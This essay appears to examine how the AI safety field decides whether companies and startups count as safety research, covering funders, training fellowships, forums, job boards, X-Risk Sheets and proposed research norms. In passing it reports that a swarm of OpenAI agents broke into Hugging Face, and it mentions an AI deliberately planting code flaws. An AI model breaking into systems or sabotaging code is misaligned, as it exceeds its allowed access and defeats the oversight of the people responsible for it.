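# How AI safety research decides whether commercial newcomers belong to the field

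## What is AI safety research, and who are the commercial newcomers?

AI safety research is work that researchers present as reducing harm from AI systems. The harms range from a chatbot helping a novice make poison to an AI system permanently escaping human control, and researchers disagree about how much attention each deserves. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Capabilities work is research or engineering that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Many disputes over who belongs to the field are about whether someone who claims to do safety work is really doing capabilities work.

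Suppose a team asks a model several thousand questions about dangerous pathogens, identifies the answers that would help someone grow one, and builds a filter to block them. This is safety work, and it doesn't make the model better at anything else. A team that works out how to train the same model with half the computing power is doing capabilities work, since the company can use the saved computing power to train a stronger model. Now suppose a team trains a second model to find mistakes in the code that the first one writes. Supervisors can use this checker to catch an AI system that plants a flaw on purpose. The same checker, unchanged, also makes a coding assistant a better product by reducing bugs. Such cases are common. For example, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs) began as alignment research and is now an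 ordinary step in product development.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about human extinction took up the term "AI safety" around 2015. In Krueger's view, they did so to gain legitimacy by sharing a label with work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that some of them later promoted a narrower term, "AI existential safety", to counter the dilution of the original. So the field's founders stretched the term some years before companies had much reason to.

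### From one institute to an industry

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. A few academics followed. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley. Until quite recently, most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", as Krueger told Transformer.

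Companies were more welcoming. In the early 2010s, people who hoped to build highly intelligent AI for everyone's benefit joined DeepMind, which gave them more resources and research time than a university could. OpenAI later played a similar role. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from the commercial side. That insulation weakened from about 2022, as both companies began selling products in earnest and tightened their control over what staff could publish. By then universities had little hope of catching up. Training a leading model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

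Donors funded non-profits for researchers who wanted to work at neither a university nor a company with products to sell. These include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR. METR tests new models for dangerous abilities, and its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022. Venture investors came last and funded startups such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability (research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings).

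*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. The columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate for the AI companies in March 2026 and concluded in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) that their safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* relays the count behind the column, which was roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

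These numbers are all uncertain. 80,000 Hours also writes that nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety jobs. Either BlueDot has taught almost everybody in the field, the field has grown a good deal since the 2025 count, or the two figures use different definitions of a safety job. The last is probably at least part of the explanation. A contractor who spent several weeks of spring 2026 counting the field for MATS, a training programme for researchers, described the same problem in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*. One funder held senior posts at four organisations. A charity for young researchers put perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort into AI risk, so it was hard to say how many of its staff should count.

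The field's growth is easier to see than its size. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Kairos and Constellation, which also run training programmes, estimate that around 2,000 AI safety research fellows will go through such programmes in 2026. That seems to be more people than the entire field had a year earlier, which 80,000 Hours put at "over a thousand". The non-profits are small, so presumably many of these fellows will end up working for companies.

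### Effective altruism and its donors

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it as a philosophy of combining compassion with "evidence and reason". Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes this definition to be fair to the movement before attacking it. The movement's favoured causes include malaria nets, cheap eye surgery and AI safety research. Some followers "earn to give", which means they try to make as much money as they can in order to donate it. The best known of them was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX turned out to be a fraud. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, recounts that FTX's collapse wiped out his promised donations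 and nearly discredited the movement.

Effective altruists are a small part of global health but dominate AI safety, partly because they arrived so early and partly because US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. Their largest institution is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The new name reflects a wider set of donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors had supplied over $200 million in 2025.

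The scale of its lead is clear from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants. These are its rough figures for the five funders with the largest sums in either year, in millions of dollars and for AI safety only:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
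| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

Some dollars appear twice in the digest, because funders also give through one another, and several entries are guesses from public information. Even so, Coefficient accounts for over 70% of the funding the digest lists for 2025. Its expected share for 2026 drops to a bit over half, partly because of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's wealth depends on a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), and it is about to become the field's third-largest funder.

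Coefficient's growth has been abrupt as well. It directed a record of just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Its AI staff expect to give away about that much for AI alone in 2026, according to their recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They write that they now prefer to look for a gap, headhunt a founder to fill it, and help the new organisation start quickly. Applicants with a different idea of what safety requires can still write in, but many organisations exist because a Coefficient grantmaker thought they should. Coefficient is also the primary funder of Transformer, which discloses this.

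### Four kinds of commercial entrant

A commercial entrant is an organisation with revenue or investors that works in AI safety, recruits from the field or claims to belong to it. The term covers very different businesses.

The largest commercial newcomers are frontier labs with safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ people who study how models misbehave, along with far more people who make the models more capable. But some frontier labs have hardly any safety staff. The contractor who counted the people in the field for MATS was surprised to find almost nobody working on safety at xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

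Startups such as Gray Swan AI and Lakera sell safety software to other companies. The software screens a model's inputs, monitors its outputs, or attacks the model to find weaknesses before criminals do. Customers buy it to avoid leaks and embarrassment in the near term, and people can disagree about how much these products address the larger dangers that worry the field's donors.

Other newcomers are capabilities companies that advertise safety. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $3 billion in two years, several times the total funding listed in the funder digest for 2025. When the MATS contractor looked, the company's entire public output was a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. Its staff, about 50 people by the contractor's estimate, may be doing excellent safety work, but nobody outside the company can tell.

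People who leave safety-funded organisations also found companies, and critics usually complain about what they took with them. Ought was a donor-funded non-profit that did alignment research. In September 2023 it spun off Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, sold it the intellectual property and moved most of the staff there. Elicit raised $22 million in early 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. The contractor wondered how the original donors felt about that. Mechanize, whose founders came from the research group Epoch AI, has drawn harsher criticism because it aims to automate work outright.

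One company can fit several of these descriptions. Anthropic is a frontier lab with a safety team, and its founders came from OpenAI. OpenAI took a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. A commenter on Coefficient's recruiting post called that grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

### What belonging brings

The obvious gain for a startup that passes for a safety organisation is money, which no longer comes only as grants. Coefficient's recruiting post describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through both donations and impact investments (stakes in companies, bought for the good the companies may do as well as the financial return). Macroscopic already invests for profit in the areas it cares about. Such a startup can therefore raise money from people who would never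 consider funding an ordinary software company.

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 could bring more money to AI safety. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund. How much of either will go to AI safety is unknown, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

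Safety organizations may need recruits more than money. Barnes has said that METR can raise the funds it needs but cannot find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview. METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. 80,000 Hours explains why employers can struggle to hire despite the 2,000 new fellows. Some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few get several offers. Many of these candidates care about the mission. An AI company can outbid any non-profit on salary, and if it can also persuade a candidate that the job is safety work, the non-profit has little left to offer.

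Belonging to the field also helps organisations that do not train models themselves get access to the labs. METR works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to assess their newest models. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start and still finances, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). An unknown group with the same skills would not have been invited. Access is uneven even inside the labs, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics do.

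The AI safety field influences policy partly through government jobs. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The field also has influence through campaign money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found in October 2026 that political committees backing AI safety had become a major funding force in the US midterm elections. Their opponent, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but reported no new donations in the latest quarter. If legislators regard a company as part of the safety field, one side of this contest will give it a hearing that an ordinary technology firm would not get.

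Companies have much to gain from safety work, but their revenue doesn't prove bad faith. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen does so no matter who sold it, and a paying customer has some reason to check that it works. Much research also needs models and computing power that only the frontier labs have.

Charitable status does not make an organisation disinterested either. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that two of the field's main donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks what a crash would do to safety funding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If that is right, a rule that admitted non-profits and excluded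 companies would leave much of the financial conflict of interest in the field.

A profit motive gives readers reason to ask what a company has not published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. Even if every published paper were sound, this selection would make the company's models look safer than they are.

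## Who decides what counts as AI safety work, and how?

Nobody has the authority to rule that a piece of research is or is not AI safety. Written definitions exist, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that even the simplest one (research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems) is in tension with how people in the field think and talk. Grantmakers, training programmes, forum moderators and job boards have to allocate money, places and attention without a settled definition, so they decide case by case.

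Older sciences have also managed without an agreed test for what belongs. Philosophers have long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else, but no proposal has settled the argument. The best known is probably Karl Popper's, that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. Schools still teach chemistry and not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) set the philosophical question aside and studied how scientists distinguish their work from non-science in practice.

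### Boundary-work

Scientists do boundary-work, in Gieryn's sense, when they publicly attribute certain characteristics to science in order to exclude some other activity as "non-science". These characteristics can concern science's methods, values, practitioners or organisation of work. The audience is usually the public and the politicians who control money and jobs.

Gieryn's fullest example is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who lectured at the Royal Institution in London. British scientists then had few jobs and poor facilities. Tyndall's friend Thomas Huxley complained in 1874 that no amount of skill in biology was sure to earn "bread and cheese". The Church and the engineers both hindered greater public support for science, and Tyndall used different arguments against each.

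The Church had power over what schools and universities taught, and the government asked it to call national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall encouraged a test in which the whole country would pray for one hospital's patients and somebody would compare the hospital's death rates before and after. The test never took place. In these disputes, Tyndall presented science as useful, empirical, sceptical of authority and free of emotion. In his account, religion could offer comfort and poetry, but nobody could check its claims about nature.

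The engineers' success was a problem for Tyndall because many Britons believed that self-taught men in workshops had achieved the Industrial Revolution without help from scientists. If they were right, there was little reason to pay for scientists. Tyndall had also fought engineers directly as scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighthouses, and resigned in protest in 1882. He distinguished science from engineering by describing science as theoretical. His example was brewers, who knew from experience which conditions made good beer but didn't know why, so they couldn't explain a spoiled batch. He also argued that engineers wanted to make money, while scientists wanted knowledge for its own sake. When people demanded practical results, he asked what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had.

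Tyndall described science differently depending on the rival. To set it apart from religion, he called it useful and based on observable facts. To set it apart from engineering, he said it sought unseen laws and had value beyond practical use. Gieryn gives a practical reason for the appeal to Homer. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists would profit from research and could therefore pay for it. Research that enriched the national culture had a better claim on public money.

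Gieryn does not think Tyndall was lying. Science is both practical and theoretical, so scientists can honestly describe it in several ways, and their interests influence which description they choose at a given time.

Tyndall wanted to extend the authority of science into areas that others controlled. Scientists also use boundary-work to exclude rivals who call themselves scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, whose followers claimed to read a person's character from bumps on the skull. The city's anatomists replied that Combe had religious and political motives, that phrenology was too vague to test, and that it relied on popular opinion over expert judgement. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's hypothesis that the part of the brain responsible for sexual activity was larger in men, and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology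 was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and told audiences to observe nature for themselves.

The anatomists won. Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused phrenologists a section of their own. Scientists took some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology but did not admit Combe.

Gieryn's last case concerns autonomy. In 1982, officials in the Reagan administration feared that open American science was helping the Soviet military, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered that universities produce basic knowledge, that very little of the leaked technology came from them, and that the government should therefore leave their research alone. The panel distanced basic science from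 weapons when it argued against secrecy, but in the same report it credited basic science with America's technological leadership and complained that federal funding had levelled off.

Gieryn's theory explains why people draw a line where they do, but not whether the line is right. The Edinburgh anatomists had posts and reputations to protect, and they were also correct that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Likewise, a donor-funded researcher who says that a startup is not doing real safety work may be competing with that startup for staff. Pointing this out is fair, but judging the researcher's claim still requires looking at the startup's work.

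### The rivals of AI safety

According to Krueger's history of the term, "AI safety" came to include engineers of self-driving cars, and the later term "AI existential safety" excluded them again.

The field's non-profits, like Tyndall, can present themselves as faster than universities and more independent than companies, with no product to sell and no communications department to satisfy. Both descriptions seem fair, though limited. On speed, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else.

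A researcher at a non-profit can play down a professor's work by talking about speed and access to models, and a startup's work by talking about the profit motive. Startup founders can likewise present their companies as faster than universities and better funded than non-profits.

The most important boundary for commercial entrants is the one between safety and capabilities. The field's gatekeepers still have to use it, although it has become unclear. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of alignment research, argues that alignment researchers advanced AI capabilities so much that the distinction has lost most of its meaning.

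### Grants

Grantmakers at a handful of funders make the most consequential decisions, and Coefficient's AI staff make more of them than anyone else. They prefer to headhunt founders, so much of the selection happens before anyone applies. People also move between funders and the organisations that depend on donors. METR, for example, has hired former employees of Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours, according to Transformer. This movement presumably makes it easier for grantmakers to assess applicants they know and harder to assess those they don't.

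Companies can qualify for this funding too. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a precedent, and donors who make impact investments are looking for companies. A founder has to persuade a grantmaker that the product fills a gap in safety and would not exist without the money. But the grantmaker can only judge the organisation as it is at the time, and a grant does not bind staff who leave to found another. Coefficient funded Epoch AI, for example, before some Epoch staff left to start Mechanize.

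Companies may also influence what grantmakers look for. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations) "misguided". He blames "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right about the cause, a frontier lab has helped decide which research counts as promising safety work, and any interpretability startup seeking funding benefits from that lab's preference.

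In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote about colleagues in natural language processing who had embraced mechanistic interpretability. They explained its attraction this way: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some of these colleagues had probably been doing similar research for years under another name. A company could likewise describe its existing work in whatever terms funders currently favour.

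### Training fellowships

MATS pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers as mentors. The programme and its mentors judge applicants on their promise as researchers, and Transformer compares the programme's admission rate to Harvard's. Much of the money for MATS and similar programmes comes from the same small group of donors that funds the rest of the field.

Smaller groups can be less formal. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to take somebody you already know. An unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet", whom Altair has to investigate. Choosing people he already knows saves time but may bring the field fewer new ideas.

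A company can't apply for a fellowship, but its researchers can serve as mentors, as many employees of frontier labs have done. Mentors help to choose who enters the field and what newcomers work on. A company can also hire fellows when they finish. A startup with five MATS alumni will look like a safety organisation to other alumni, but MATS chose those five as individuals, perhaps before the startup existed, so their selection is no evidence about the work they do there.

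### Forum membership

Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand, as *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes. Users then vote posts and comments up or down, and established users' votes count for more.

The Alignment Forum is stricter. Would-be members must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the site advises them to write a lot of excellent material about alignment and post it to LessWrong. The moderators say explicitly that having a job in AI alignment is not enough. Of the gates described here, this is probably the hardest to get through with money, because an impressive employer and a large salary don't help and the evidence is public. Outsiders can read the posts and disagree with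 the decision.

An employee of a company can still become a member by writing good posts if the employer allows it, which favours companies that are relaxed about publishing. Staff at Safe Superintelligence, whose whole public output was once 217 words, would have little to show from their work there. This route also favours companies whose staff were active on LessWrong before they joined, since they bring their reputations with them. Existing members judge which posts are "excellent", so somebody with an unfamiliar idea of what alignment requires has a harder time getting in.

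### Job boards

80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on problems it considers important, including risks from AI. Its staff decide which vacancies to list. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the board should stop listing any OpenAI jobs. OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and several of its senior safety researchers had recently left. Arnold thought that the company no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt, and that new recruits would trust a listing more than they should.

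Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly but kept listing the company's jobs in information security and direct safety work. Barnes did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. The board had already stopped advertising OpenAI jobs with only a loose connection to safety.

Under this approach, a job can pass even if the company offering it does not. That makes sense if a good person in a safety role makes a bad company somewhat less dangerous, but less so if the main effect is to give the company talent and a better reputation, which was roughly Arnold's worry. The approach also relies heavily on job descriptions, which employers write themselves. A company that calls a product reliability role "safety" has a fair chance of reaching candidates who would have ignored the same job with its ordinary title.

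### A community more than a set of institutions

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, looked at how such institutions fit together. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and analysed four places where this community forms its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

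They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one. The groups shared an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the long-run future matters a great deal morally). People who read the forums go on to write the papers, and the papers attract more people to the forums. Members then move into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a continuing say in public debate about AI.

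The paper illustrates this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings, so has joined a company without leaving the community. On this account, people belong to the community because they share certain ideas, and some of them have always worked for companies. A startup founded by such people is therefore part of the community from the start, while a university laboratory with no connection to them is not.

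An important limitation of the study is that it describes one community in depth and mostly leaves out its neighbours. AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on documented present-day harms, also have their own networks and ideas of what matters. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusually self-contained or typical of a young field. The study also describes AI safety around the time of FTX's collapse, when the field was much smaller.

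### X-Risk Sheets

All of these gates rely heavily on the judgement of insiders, who rarely have to publish their reasons. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a written alternative called the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that researchers fill in and attach to any paper they claim reduces existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.

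The sheets are partly a response to safety papers that advance capabilities. Making a model more truthful sounds like safety work, for example, but one way to do it is to make the model more accurate in general, which every developer wants anyway. Authors therefore have to address whether their paper improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. They also have to explain how it would reduce existential risk.

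Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to accept research that reduces risk indirectly as well as research that directly prevents a specific disaster. Safety engineers in other industries have learned that accidents usually have many contributing causes, such as operators tired of false alarms, managers under pressure to deliver, or an understaffed safety team. The sheet therefore has one question about direct effects and another about "diffuse" ones. This is reasonable, but it also lets an imaginative author connect many kinds of research to safety.

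*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote, includes a completed sheet. Under direct effects, the sheet lists countering highly persuasive or manipulative AI systems and the erosion of people's ability to reason. Under diffuse effects, the answer is that automated forecasts could one day help legislatures, regulators and company managers make better decisions, which would make conflict less likely and so reduce the pressure to turn AI into weapons. Each step is possible, but a company that sells forecasts to hedge funds could give nearly the same answers, and it is not obvious that anyone would want to call it a safety organisation.

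One critic compared the sheets to the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running an experiment. In the critic's experience, students kept to their original plans and bent their answers to fit just before the deadline. The critic also found the forecasting paper's sheet unconvincing.

ThomasW, who worked for Hendrycks but was speaking personally, accepted that people would exploit the questionnaires, but replied that they already exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness, and can do so more easily. The questionnaire committed the forecasting researchers to a single public account of their paper's relevance to safety, whereas without it they could have adjusted their story for each funder. Researchers whose paper is mostly about capabilities must either admit it or construct a "contorted and falsifiable argument" that it is not. ThomasW would be wary of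 requiring questionnaires at every conference, but was comfortable with requiring them from anyone who wants AI safety funding.

This reply makes a mostly persuasive case against vagueness, but the sheets only help if somebody reads them and challenges the answers. ThomasW acknowledges that no questionnaire can help funders who only check that the boxes are full. In this exchange, for example, the critic could object to the forecasting paper's answers because they were written down but, as ThomasW pointed out, had not said what was wrong with them. The sheet is easy for a commercial entrant to complete, and its questions are about the effects of the research, not who paid for it.

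### A code of research norms

In July 2026, Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposed something much more demanding in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie first contrasts mainstream AI researchers, who show what a system can do and report its average performance, with alignment researchers, who have to show what it will not do, even in the worst case. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent in most of AI, but the other 0.1% could include a catastrophe. This contrast is boundary-work much like Tyndall's, and it may also be correct.

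If safety claims need stronger evidence than other claims, researchers need stricter habits. Navaie sets out eight principles, which include releasing code and data, reporting failures as well as successes, disclosing funding and conflicts of interest, and getting an independent team to try to break the most important results. Reviewers give a paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each principle. The demands increase with the stakes. A researcher with an early idea only has to label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts, while one whose results will justify releasing a model has to meet all eight principles, with exceptions only for documented information hazards.

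Companies could comply without publishing everything. Navaie allows four levels of disclosure, including one at which researchers share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders. A committee must approve and publicly record each restriction. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company's own safety team can replace the committee's external expert, but claims to reduce catastrophic risk still require a named outside reviewer. Authors must also disclose any access to models or computing power that an outside replicator would lack. A commercial entrant can therefore pass with investors and trade secrets if it discloses that it has them.

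Navaie anticipates the objection critics made to X-Risk Sheets, and expects some well-resourced organisations to produce convincing paperwork with little behind it. To make this risky, Navaie proposes that conferences and funders check a random sample of papers. A lottery would also decide which major claims an independent team checks, so that a lab could not avoid checks on its strongest claims by presenting them as lower-stakes.

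The evidence that the field needs such a code is suggestive but thin. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie scored the papers alone, and with so few of them, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%.

A separate audit applied the eight principles to eight influential papers. A second person scored three of them and agreed with 83% of the original marks. All four research areas in the audit scored zero on the principle covering full reporting and conflicts of interest. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but this looks overstated, because three of the four areas score between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 in the paper's own table.

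An academic looking for influential alignment research chose eight papers. Seven came at least partly from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a commercial product.

A lab that adopted the code alone would pay for documentation and hostile replication while its competitors did not. Navaie therefore wants the existing gatekeepers to impose it. Conferences could require it for papers that make serious safety claims, regulators could write it into their codes of practice, and funders could set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. Navaie presents this as a remedy for the reliance on trust and reputation that Ahmed and colleagues observed, because outsiders could check a claim without knowing the people who made it.

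The code applies to any research presented as advancing alignment, and Navaie does not offer a test of whether it does. A startup could score well by publishing its data, welcoming replication and naming all its investors, even if the main effect of its method were to make models more capable.

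## What should the definition of AI safety research be?

Suppose a company that sells a customer-service chatbot publishes a new training method. The chatbot now follows complicated instructions correctly 80% of the time, up from 70%, and refuses 95% of harmful requests, up from 85%, because of this method. The company wants to speak at safety workshops, recruit from the field and apply for a grant.

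Whether the paper is AI safety research depends on the criterion, which could be the authors' goal, what the method does, the paper's topic, or who wrote it.

### Aim

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the simplest definition the Safety Conception. Under it, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Harms of any size count, so studies of biased hiring software and of AI-assisted bioterrorism both qualify. The definition excludes some ethical work on AI, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over these systems or on how AI could improve political representation, because that work has a goal other than reducing harm.

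Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if they saw it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they often don't follow it, and quote what researchers and organisations have written about themselves. Some limit the field to catastrophes from future systems. The AI Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which studies how machines and the organisations around them fail. That would exclude proposals to license the largest models and philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power.

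These quotations show that prominent people use narrower definitions, but not how common such definitions are. Published papers give a rather different impression. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and counted 2,182 as safety research. Only 28 of those (about 1%) were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The researchers behind that 72% may well have had catastrophes in mind, but the same techniques apply to smaller harms.

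This fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's first argument for keeping the broad definition, which is that it explains why the field's typical projects belong together. Most of these projects are experiments on existing models and have no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, so a definition that covered only the bomb-making instructions would split one problem in two.

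Harding and Kirk-Giannini's other argument is about consequences. They compare a research community that backs whichever projects are expected to reduce harm most with one that considers only catastrophes and one that considers only engineering. The first community can back any project the others can, and never has to ignore a better one because it falls outside the boundary. It would fund work on catastrophes if that were the best use of its money, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect it isn't.

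This assumes that the broad community can tell which projects reduce harm most. It may instead favour harms that are easy to measure, such as discriminatory loan decisions, over a catastrophe that has never happened and whose victims nobody can count. A narrower community could then do more good, if it is right about the danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more convincing about gatekeeping. Two teams can run nearly identical experiments, and only the team that already worries about catastrophe will add a paragraph about future systems. Requiring that paragraph therefore selects for people who share the field's beliefs.

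Under the Safety Conception, the chatbot paper qualifies if its authors set out to reduce harmful answers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list training on human preferences among their examples of safety work, and they allow a project to belong to several fields at once, so also improving instruction-following doesn't disqualify the paper. The best evidence of that aim would be a document written before the results, such as a research plan or an early list of tests, but readers rarely see these. A company whose product update happened to increase refusals could claim in a paper's introduction that this was its aim.

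Even a paper's stated aim can be hard to judge. Silva had two language models decide from titles and abstracts whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper or a side note. They agreed 85% of the time, but most papers passed, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. A statistic better suited to lopsided data gave 0.79, and a human who reviewed 34 of the disagreements sided with the study's main model in 29. A careful reader can probably sort most abstracts by stated aim, but a company writes its own abstracts and so chooses what aim to state.

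### Effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer to measure what the method does. They observe that a smarter model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it has the wrong goals. A team that improves a safety score by making its model smarter in general may therefore not have made anyone safer. They call the gain in general ability that accompanies a safety improvement a capabilities externality. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which means raising safety by more than it would have risen anyway as models improved.

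Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those a model was trained on. A driverless car, for instance, should recognise that an object is unfamiliar, and not confidently mistake it for a plastic bag. They plotted image-recognition models by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by how well they detected anomalies. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones also detected anomalies better. A method that raised accuracy therefore improved detection too, but only by about as much as the extra accuracy would predict. The plot also showed that researchers can improve detection without much change in accuracy, which Hendrycks and Mazeika regard as differential safety progress.

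The same reasoning works for the chatbot. Write S(c) for the safety score that ordinary models reach at capability c. A method that takes a model from capability c₀ and safety s₀ to capability c₁ and safety s₁ improves the balance if

s₁ − s₀ > S(c₁) − S(c₀).

The chatbot's refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 10 percentage points. Suppose its scores on general tests of reasoning and coding also rose, and that ordinary models with the higher scores refuse harmful requests 3 points more often than those with the lower scores. Then the other 7 points are a real improvement in the balance between safety and ability. If ordinary models would have gained 12 points, the chatbot is now less safe than expected for a model of its ability.

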